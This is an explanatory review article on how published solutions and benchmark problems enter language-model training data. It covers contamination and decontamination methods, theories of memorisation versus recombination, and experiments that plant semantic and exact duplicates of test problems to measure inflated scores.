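# Solved Problems in AI Training Data: Effects on Measured Ability and on the Value of Original Research

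## How published solutions enter language models and why it matters

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns nearly all of its abilities from existing text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models on trillions of words of web pages, books, computer code and academic papers. Much of this material consists of problems with solutions, such as exam questions with worked answers, programming exercises, and theorems with proofs. When a model answers a question correctly, a reader can't tell from the output whether the model worked out the answer or encountered it in training.

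For some years, published solutions in training data mostly worried the people who build tests of AI. They now affect research too. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list cases from May to August 2026 in which AI systems settled open problems (problems with no known published solution). In the first, an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Such cases raise the question of what a correct answer shows about a model's abilities. They also raise the question of what it is still worth to solve a problem oneself, since a published solution becomes training material for later models, and a stranger may then be able to get it just by asking.

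### From raw text to a finished model

Commercial developers disclose little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, disclosed nearly everything about its own when it released the Olmo 3 models together with the datasets behind them (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Training begins with pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. Put as a formula, it pushes down the sum, over all positions in the text, of

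−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the text is a proof, this sum falls as the model gets better at continuing the proof, whether it has learned the reasoning or only the wording. The Olmo 3 team trained the model this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained the model on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and questions with answers, a stage it calls midtraining.

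Post-training then teaches the model to respond usefully to requests. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, this took three steps. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers, many of them written by other AI models. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of answers, shifting it towards the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks many of its answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what led to correct ones. A solved problem can enter at any of these steps, sometimes with its full solution and sometimes only as a question with a checkable answer.

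### The routes a solution can take

The most obvious way for a published solution to enter a language model is through the paper itself. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, compared with 76.1% for general web pages and 6.89% for code from GitHub, where programmers share their work. Papers from arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post manuscripts, supplied only 0.86%, but that was still 50.8 billion tokens. The developers' full arXiv collection contained 21.4 billion tokens, so the model trained on each paper more than twice on average.

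Important results also get retold. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes a slow process he calls canonicalisation, in which mathematicians restate a theorem at its proper level of generality, find a better proof and put it in the textbooks. In his view, AI tools are trained on the output of that process. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union about the model Claude Opus 5, lists sources that include acquired physical texts, mathematics sites, reference sites and open-source software. It also lists conversations that users have allowed the company to train on. An unpublished proof that someone has discussed with a chatbot could therefore end up in a later model.

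Developers often rewrite forum discussions and exercises before training models on them. The Olmo team selected Reddit communities on academic subjects and had an OpenAI model turn their posts and replies into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion tokens of midtraining data. For mathematics, the team took the 7,500 practice problems from the MATH benchmark and generated 100 similar problems from each, with solutions written as Python programs and as conversations. Training on the practice problems is legitimate because the test uses different ones, but some of the 750,000 variants may well match a test problem in everything except wording.

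Research papers now get the same treatment. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company ByteDance used 1.8 million arXiv papers. They kept the sections of each paper word for word and had a model invent a request to write the paper, an overall plan, and a passage of deliberation that might have preceded each section. This turned about 30 billion tokens of papers into 57 to 60 billion tokens of training text. The generating model could see the finished section when it wrote the deliberation, but the model in training sees the deliberation first and then has to predict the section. It learns the published result along with a plausible account of how an author might plan and present it. The team also used the same kind of source to make about 200,000 tasks with answers for finetuning.

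A solution can also reach a model without training, because many chatbots search the web while composing an answer. Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, quoted in part by the programmer Simon Willison, include a notice about recent export controls, explain that the events happened after the model's training data ends, and tell the model to check for newer information when it can search. Looking up an answer doesn't change the model, but it affects a test of the model's abilities in much the same way as a stored answer would. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore cut their test systems off from the internet and gave them an offline library of 476,000 pure mathematics papers, none later than 2022.

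### Contamination, and two ways to guard against it

Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's test problems, their solutions or close equivalents. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms. An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test problem word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test problem.

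Their example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. One task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3]]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's own solution loops through a stack of unfinished lists. The researchers found a function in Olmo 3's training data that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs share hardly any text, but a model that has learned one has little left to work out for the other. The definition also includes training problems more general than the test problem, which matters in mathematics because an exercise is often a special case of a known theorem.

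Decontamination means removing test problems from the data before training, usually by matching strings of text. The Olmo team's program samples short runs of consecutive words from each document and looks them up in the benchmarks. When a run matches, the program checks the text on either side and discards the document if enough of that matches too. This works on copies but can miss semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for about three quarters of the problems in one programming benchmark and for every problem in MBPP, and they tested several published decontamination methods on the pairs they had confirmed. The best single method, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for matching strings of 50 characters and removed 6.5% of the pairs from the first benchmark. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the pairs for that benchmark and 0.57% for MBPP. Song,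 Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that exact matching can also miss fragments of solutions and forum discussions.

The other safeguard is to test a model on problems first solved after its training cutoff, the date after which nothing published is in its training data. The model cannot have seen those solutions in training. In practice, a model may not have a single cutoff. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives one month for each model, such as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. But the company's disclosure for Claude Opus 5 describes many datasets with different end dates, some running to July 2026, the month of release. In Olmo 3's training data, the arXiv papers end in April 2023, the main web crawl in December 2024 and a smaller scientific crawl in June 2025. A test is safe only if its problems were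 first solved after the latest of a model's end dates.

### What contamination does to a score

Let c be the share of a benchmark's problems that a model has seen in training. Then

observed score = c × accuracy on seen problems + (1 − c) × accuracy on unseen problems

Suppose a model has seen 30% of the problems in a test, and solves 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. If it would have solved 60% of the seen problems without having seen them, its true accuracy is 60% and contamination has added 10.5 points. That increase equals the fraction of the test it had seen (c) times the gap between the two accuracies. A model that had seen none of the test and solved 65% of it would rank lower, even though its true accuracy is higher.

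Outsiders usually know only the total score. Suppose accuracy on seen problems is again 95%. A model that has seen a tenth of the test and solves about 68% of the rest would score 70.5%, and so would a model that has seen half and solves 46% of the rest.

The arithmetic also assumes that seen and unseen problems are equally hard, which may not be true. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier programming problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data. If the same is true here, some of the 35-point gap comes from the difference in difficulty, and the model's true accuracy is somewhat above 60%.

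Having seen a problem does not always help a model solve it. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice, once with the contaminated documents and once without. Removing the documents substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including two reading-comprehension tests. But it raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked in full. Following another team, they attribute this to the leaked copies having a different format from the test. The result is a reason to distinguish contamination, which is a property of the data, from memorisation, which is success that depends on the model having seen the problem or its solution.

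The opposite error is also possible. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of some benchmark problems, accuracy often rose on the benchmark's other problems too, but mostly not on related benchmarks. They call this shallow generalisation. Where this occurs, even the 60% on unseen problems overstates ability in the wider subject.

### From reproduction to recombination

There is no average to take with a single research problem, and classifying it as "seen" or "unseen" is too coarse. Tao lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts that announcements of AI results often omit, along with the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human help.

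Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, say the phrase covers a spectrum. At one end, the solution is already in the literature, and hence in the training data, and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies known results and techniques or combines them in a way that no single source does. This can be legitimate research mathematics, and humans often solve open problems in the same way. A semantic duplicate falls somewhere between, since it contains the decisive idea but the model must still recognise that the idea applies.

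Testing a model on open problems ensures that it has not seen the solutions in training, provided that the problems really are open. In October 2025, OpenAI staff presented ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős as solved by GPT-5, but solutions to all ten were already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark from 68 open conjectures, most of them also posed by Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. No proof of any of them was known in August 2026, so a model with an earlier cutoff cannot have learned one. Later models may learn solutions published after that date, so Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any conjectures solved before a model's cutoff when testing it.

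The solution to an open problem, even a famous one, may be only a small, previously overlooked change to an existing method. Experts can need a good deal of time to tell a new idea from repackaged work. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but judging how original it is takes someone who knows the literature.

### Two kinds of value

That judgement also affects people, because much of the credit in research goes to whoever did something first. "Value" here means both the solver's reward, such as priority, prizes, a job or a promotion, and the understanding that the solver and later readers gain. Tao quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that success in mathematics depends on "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

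Getting credit for solving a problem first and learning from the work have usually gone together. People who solved a hard problem tended to gain a new technique, students to teach it to and a reputation, and Tao argues that this is why mathematicians could treat solved problems as a stand-in for their other aims. But either can occur without the other. A student who independently proves a theorem first proved in 1950 gets no credit but may learn a great deal. Conversely, Tao reports that people have sent AI-generated proofs to the Erdős problems website while saying they were unqualified to check them. If such a proof is correct, its sender may have a claim to be first without understanding it.

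Training on published work affects each kind of value differently. A model that can reproduce a proof makes the proof easier to obtain, but each reader still has to work to understand it. The reward depends on a visible link between a result and the person who found it, and that link is more easily lost. When Xu and colleagues prepared their 1.8 million papers, they removed the reference lists and citation markers so that the text would not point to material the model could not see. This left the theorems in the text, often without the names of the people who had proved them.

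## Theory: what separates memorising from combining known results

Deciding whether a model remembered a proof or assembled it from other material requires a definition of remembering. Most definitions in use came from concerns about privacy and copyright, where the harm is a leaked phone number or a copied page. They give odd results in mathematics, where the same proof can be worded in many ways.

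### Repeating a text word for word

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the most literal definition of memorising. It splits a passage from the training data into an opening of k tokens and a continuation. The continuation is extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it exactly when it is given the opening and always chooses the most probable next token.

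They tried this on GPT-Neo, a family of models whose training data is public, using a sample weighted towards passages that occur many times. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), completed 33% of the passages correctly when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a short prompt can miss much of what a model has stored. To see how much was lucky guessing, they gave the same openings to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

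The definition can produce both false positives and false negatives. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2^100. A model that can do arithmetic will produce the right digits whether or not it has seen them. False negatives matter more for research. If a model reproduces a published argument in new notation, with the lemmas in a different order, the test can miss it because no run of 50 tokens need match.

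### Training with and without the text

Counterfactual memorisation avoids comparing strings. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

mem(x) = (expected performance on x of models trained with x) − (expected performance on x of models trained without x)

Each of 400 small models trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. Performance was the share of the document's tokens that a model predicted correctly, but the formula also works with other measures, such as how often a model solves the problem whose solution the document contains.

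Here are some invented figures for that second measure.

| Document | Success with it | Success without it | mem(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only proof of an obscure lemma | 80% | 15% | 0.65 |
| The solution to a routine exercise | 97% | 96% | 0.01 |
| One of fifty write-ups of a famous theorem | 97% | 96% | 0.01 |

The exercise gets a low score because the model can solve it without having seen the solution, and the famous theorem gets the same score because the other forty-nine write-ups are still in the data. Deleting all fifty would distinguish the two cases. Success on the theorem might fall to 20%, giving a score of 0.77, while success on the exercise would hardly change even if every copy of its solution were deleted.

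Among about 38,000 documents that had near-duplicates in the data, Zhang and colleagues found that memorisation scores tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). This suited their aim of filtering out common knowledge and isolating rare details. But testing whether a model knew a published solution requires deleting every version of it from the training data. The same subtraction, with a different test item in place of x, measures how much one document affects performance on another. Attempts to trace answers to their sources start from that idea.

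### Why a good learner memorises rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that for many kinds of data a learner can't do well without memorising, so memorisation isn't always a defect that better training would remove.

He studies classification, in which a learner sees n labelled examples, such as photographs of birds and other things, and must then label new ones. Each class contains many subpopulations (species, poses, lighting), and a large share of them are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Some subpopulations will appear exactly once in the training data. If the learner can't infer the label of such an example from the other examples, it has to store the label or get it wrong.

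When a training set of n examples contains only one from a subpopulation, storing that example's label is useful if the subpopulation makes up around 1/n of all data, because the label will probably help with later examples from the same subpopulation. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the stored label is almost useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to store the useless labels along with the useful ones.

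Feldman also calculates what it costs not to. A learner's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ times the expected number of once-seen examples that it gets wrong, where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is just the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once.

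In his numerical example there are 50,000 possible items, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the learner sees n = 50,000 examples. τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are of items that appear only once. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on those examples gets nine tenths of them wrong, so the excess error is at least 0.9 × 0.17n × 0.47/n, or about 7 percentage points. This is a large loss, since the best achievable error in this case is about 15%.

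Mathematics plausibly has a long tail too. A later problem may need a trick that appears in a single paper from the 1970s, and a model may be unable to rediscover it. Feldman's condition that the learner can't infer the label covers cases where the inference is possible in principle but takes too much computation, as with a hard lemma. If the analogy holds, a model that is good at new problems will also have memorised many old results, and evidence that it has memorised a lemma doesn't show that it is only reciting. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a learner combine features in new ways.

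This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns labels, not proofs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites image and language experiments that support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so the better it predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs. They count as memorised only the bits that the model under study saves compared with a reference model, which represents general knowledge. If the reference model needs 900 bits to encode a proof and the model under study needs 200, the latter has memorised 700 bits about the proof. For ordinary text, though, their reference model was trained on a larger collection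 that included the training data of the model under study. It would therefore predict a famous proof about as well, and the measured memorisation would be close to zero.

To measure the most a model can memorise, researchers trained small models (100,000 to 20 million parameters) on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. The models memorised small collections of sequences completely. With larger collections, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

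If the same rate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes on disk. That is about 2,000 times the model's capacity, so the model can't store most of the text verbatim. Divided evenly, the capacity comes to about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a proof of 1,000 tokens.

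*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to another family of small models and got about 0.78 bits per parameter instead of 3.6. Nobody has shown that either rate holds at 8 billion parameters. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the rate, because the entire model takes up about 32 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of the text.

A model can still memorise a famous solution despite its limited capacity, because it doesn't divide that capacity evenly. If storing a 1,000-token proof takes 3,000 bits, 28.8 billion bits would hold 9.6 million such proofs, more than enough for the well-known ones. Training also favours these proofs because they are repeated often. It lowers the sum of prediction errors over the whole text, so storing a passage that occurs 256 times helps 256 times as much as storing it would if it occurred once. Carlini and colleagues found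 that extraction rose steadily with the number of copies. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their text before training, so their results are weak evidence about solutions that many people have copied.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) show in *Hubble* that corpus size also affects memorisation. They inserted the same passages into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and for a given number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorised less. This should help keep an obscure proof out of a model's memory. It probably does little to prevent memorisation of a standard theorem, since a larger collection of web pages and papers also contains more retellings of it.

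### Approximate retrieval or reusable procedures

If a model can't hold most of its training text, it must keep something more compact, and researchers disagree about what that is. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, says that models perform "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, but on his account a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of its training text, and isn't guaranteed to reproduce even a text it was trained on. He thinks this explains both models' apparent creativity and their fabrications. Spiesberger and colleagues describe a version of this view in which some outputs are combinations of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity.

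His main evidence came from planning puzzles. In Blocks World, where the task is to stack blocks into a given arrangement, GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30% of the time. When his group replaced the names of the actions and objects with unfamiliar ones, without changing the puzzles' logic, GPT-4's performance collapsed. Ordinary planning software was unaffected. He compares the problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have tested reasoning at first but now mostly tests preparation. He admits it is hard to tell memory from reasoning in people too.

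The opposing view is that a model learns procedures in training, such as how to find common factors, and can apply them to new material in new combinations. An early argument for this view relied on counting combinations. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) asked models to write a few sentences on a given topic that displayed k skills picked at random from a list, for example a metaphor, a red herring and a piece of formal logic. With 1,000 skills there are more than 10¹² ways to choose five, far too many for the training text to contain them all. The test itself used about 100 skills and 100 topics, which still gives roughly 8 billion combinations for k = 5. The paper estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with k = 5 combined skills and a topic that had not appeared together in its training text.

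This is good evidence against copying, but weaker evidence against Kambhampati's view, since he expects models to recombine material from their training data. He thinks the hard part of planning is getting the steps to work together when one can undo another. A metaphor and a red herring rarely interfere with each other, but the steps of a proof depend on one another.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a task where the pieces do have to fit together. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 28 as (7 − 2) × 5 + 3. A solution's shape is determined by which results feed into which. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and found solutions with shapes absent from training. But they mastered balanced solutions,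 which split the work evenly between two sub-calculations, before long lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed unreliable even when they were no deeper than others. So the models could reuse parts in new arrangements, but their success depended on the arrangement in a way one would not expect of a conventional program.

Whether a model needs to see examples of combining results is less clear. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of small algebra problems, each using the answer to the one before. Models that had first seen worked chains of two learned to solve chains of three to five through reinforcement learning, while models that had learned only the separate steps made no progress. That conflicts with earlier work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports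 a result closer to the first, in which training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on linked triples from 40% to 69%. If models do learn from examples how to combine results, a published proof teaches them both its theorem and a way to fit lemmas together.

The two views predict different things about unseen combinations. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) compares AI agents that look up stored cases with agents that learn a rule in their parameters. 1,000 techniques form 499,500 pairs. A system that can only handle pairs it has stored needs about 450,000 of them to reach 90% accuracy on pairs drawn at random. A system that has learned the rule for combining techniques can reach the same accuracy with far fewer. Retrieval from a model's parameters is fuzzier than a lookup, so the contrast would be less stark, but on the retrieval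 view accuracy should still depend on how close a problem is to something in the training data. On the procedural view, it should depend mainly on whether the model has mastered the parts and on how many steps the solution takes.

Later results have made the strict form of the retrieval view hard to defend. OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, and a few days later the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that one of them was a problem he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. A model that needed a close precedent for each answer could not have produced these solutions. A defender of the retrieval view can reply that Kambhampati always allowed for models that generate ideas while something else checks them, and that a long enough search will turn up a good idea. But if "retrieval" includes joining distant fragments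 into an argument that no one had made before, it means the same thing as recombination, and the remaining dispute is about how original recombination can be.

### When a new combination is original

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three forms of creativity and holds that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity works within an existing set of rules and finds what they allow. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they previously could not. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) cites a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of exploration, and the invention of non-Euclidean geometry as an example of transformation.

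*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned these into mathematics tests. For exploration, a model practises counting rectangles in an octagon, then must count them in a twelve-sided figure. For combination, it practises finding common factors of integers and roots of polynomials, then must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which share the factor x² + 1. For transformation, it learns to count words made from a limited stock of letters by going through the cases, then must count words of length n when there are n − 1 copies each of three letters. Going through the cases doesn't work for general n, but there are 3ⁿ possible strings, and only the three that repeat a single letter need more copies than are available, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

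Extra training helped the models of mid-2025 a good deal with exploration, less with combination and hardly at all with transformation. Those models are long out of date. The transformation test is also less demanding than its name suggests, since counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard textbook method. A model that switches to it has changed its approach without adding anything new to mathematics.

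Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. A student who independently proves a theorem from 1950 is creative only in the first sense. For a model, the nearest equivalent of "new to the person" is "absent from the training data", which outsiders can seldom establish.

Human mathematicians also combine known results, and their work can still be regarded as original. Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no machine can solve certain well-defined problems is an example. Its method was combinational, because it applied an argument Georg Cantor published in 1891 to computation. But Turing also had to define what a computing machine was, and this central concept was transformational and at least as important as the proof.

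Combining known results can be original, and its originality depends on how hard the combination was to find. There are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose five lemmas from a thousand, and nearly all of these combinations prove nothing. Little work is left if a survey article already suggests combining two particular results, but if the results come from fields whose specialists don't read one another's work, picking them out may be most of the achievement.

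Some researchers think invention is a separate ability. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that skill at recombination and search is no evidence of skill at inventing basic concepts. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that current models can prove new theorems from established premises but can't formulate original premises, partly because they sample from a model of existing human language. The sampling argument is weak as it stands, because such a model can assign probability to sentences that nobody has written, including definitions. The first paper's argument is harder to dismiss, because an AI that solves an open problem using terms and a question supplied by others hasn't had to show that it can invent concepts.

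### Observations that would separate the accounts

The clearest test of memorisation would be to delete every version of a solution from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it still solves the problem. If it fails, the original model had relied on having seen the solution. If it succeeds, it may have adapted a solution to a similar problem. Deleting papers that use the same key step on similar problems, then retraining again, would show how much the model depended on them.

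Altering the problem is a test that takes less work. Renaming the objects, as Kambhampati did, leaves the logic intact, so a model using a robust procedure should still solve the problem. But a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret, because people also make mistakes with unfamiliar notation. Changing a condition so that the well-known answer becomes wrong is more informative. A model that still gives that answer is probably retrieving it, while one that makes a mistake halfway through a suitable new argument probably isn't.

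Researchers can also hold the component skills fixed and vary which combinations appear in training. The results favour retrieval if accuracy on a new combination depends on whether training included a similar one, and procedures if it depends on the number of steps. The shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found falls in between, because the model has learned something it can reuse, but only on problems of a familiar type.

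A correct answer to a problem that really was open must involve at least combining known results. The remaining questions are how distantly related those results were and whether anyone had already suggested combining them. The answers may differ from one step to the next, since a model could recall one lemma almost word for word, carry out a calculation by a general method, and choose the overall strategy because it resembles a proof in another field.

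Outsiders can't run the deletion test on commercial models, because they have neither the data nor the computing power. Even a developer would struggle to find every version of a famous proof among trillions of tokens. Adding a solution that was not already in the data is much easier.

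## Experiments that plant answers in the training data

Several research teams have deliberately put test answers into training data. They train a model twice in the same way, once with the planted answers and once without, so any difference in scores beyond random variation must come from the answers. An early example, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), trained GPT-2 models from scratch on data that contained either the test's questions alone or the questions with their answers. Later teams have also planted reworded questions and tracked the effect through further stages of training.

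### What real leaks look like

To make planted data realistic, researchers first have to find out what leaks into real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, including a 1% random sample of the pretraining and midtraining data and all of the post-training data for the Instruct version.

An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. For two lists a and b,

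similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is the cosine of the angle between them, and equals 1 when they point the same way. For each test problem, the team took 100 highly similar texts from each of five datasets. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then decided which of these were semantic duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that the judge had accepted.

A problem's closest match was often not a duplicate. In CodeForces, a set of 468 programming contest problems, 28.4% had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had one among their 100 closest matches.

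The finding that every problem in MBPP, the set of short programming tasks, has a duplicate looks solid, because about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates. The CodeForces result is less certain. The team confirmed 1,150 pairs, about two and a half per problem, from up to 500 candidates per problem. A false-alarm rate of half a percent would produce that many by itself, though the stronger model's check reduces this risk. The count could also be too low, because the judge missed 30% of the hand-labelled CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and the team did not search 99% of the pretraining data.

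In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the two texts posed different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 10% were ordinary paraphrases, and 15% were nearly word for word. It is debatable whether the largest group counts as contamination, since a student who applies an algorithm from one exercise to another is usually considered to have learned it. However, the judge was instructed to exclude pairs that share only a common technique.

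These proportions help explain why even the best single decontamination method caught only 6.5% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs. Olmo 3's procedure removed 5.8% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs, and the procedure Anthropic describes for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%. The comparison somewhat understates how well string matching works, because the Olmo team had already filtered this data and removed the duplicates it caught, but only the duplicates that remain after filtering can affect a model's score.

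The results of string matching also depend heavily on the length of the match. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a set of 11 million questions that GPT models wrote in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Only 22 of them shared a run of 13 words with a test question, while about 38,000 shared a run of eight. Most of the 38,000 may be harmless, since school problems reuse stock phrases, so neither number measures how many questions leaked. The OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes an attempt to remove all MATH benchmark problems from the training data by string matching, but gives no strong guarantee that it succeeded, because people post rephrased versions online.

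### Training on half of a test

After finding natural duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues made their own and measured the effect of training on them. They split each of three benchmarks in half, finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning in the training answers.

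Two of the benchmarks, MuSR and ZebraLogic, consist of puzzles. MuSR has murder mysteries several paragraphs long, each with two suspects, and ZebraLogic has grids that the solver fills in from clues. To make semantic duplicates of a mystery, the team kept the logic that identifies the murderer, changed the facts about the innocent suspect and had GPT-4 write a new story. Each benchmark also had a control, a different test of a supposedly similar ability.

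| Benchmark | Before finetuning | After exact duplicates (seen / unseen half) | After semantic duplicates (seen / unseen half) | Control test, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

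Results differed across the three benchmarks. On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on mysteries it had never seen, as much as on those it had, so the gain came mainly from learning how to solve this type of puzzle rather than from remembering answers. On ZebraLogic, only exact duplicates helped, and a more heavily altered set of duplicates lowered accuracy to 28%. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mostly with problems the model had seen, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with seen and unseen problems.

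MuSR is the clearest case of shallow generalisation, a gain confined to one test. MBPP doesn't fit that pattern well, because semantic duplicates also raised the score by almost 12 points on its control, HumanEval, which is another set of short programming tasks. The controls for the two puzzle benchmarks, MuSR and ZebraLogic, are weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories that served as MuSR's control, where guessing gives about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. ZebraLogic's control consists of science questions rather than puzzles.

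It is also unclear how much of the MuSR gain depends on duplication. When the team finetuned the model on the most similar texts in Olmo's data that weren't duplicates, accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%. But Olmo's data contained nothing resembling a MuSR mystery, so this comparison can't show whether duplicates of test problems help more than new puzzles of the same type. The worked reasoning also mattered, since accuracy reached about 82% instead of 87% with a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the teacher. Newly invented mysteries with good worked solutions might have helped as much as the duplicates did.

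*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Both of its models first train on 660 questions from GSM8K's official training set. The contaminated model then also trains on 660 of the 1,319 test questions, leaving 659 unseen. Because the clean model has also trained on questions of the same type, familiarity with the format can explain less of the difference between the two models.

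### A more realistic dose

Finetuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to match the natural rate. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts had been duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts. They therefore took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A third version of the data contained 500 exact duplicates instead. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

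| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models, but the evidence is stronger for the two Qwen models than for Olmo. After five passes, Olmo's clean and contaminated versions both scored about 57%, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version got worse.

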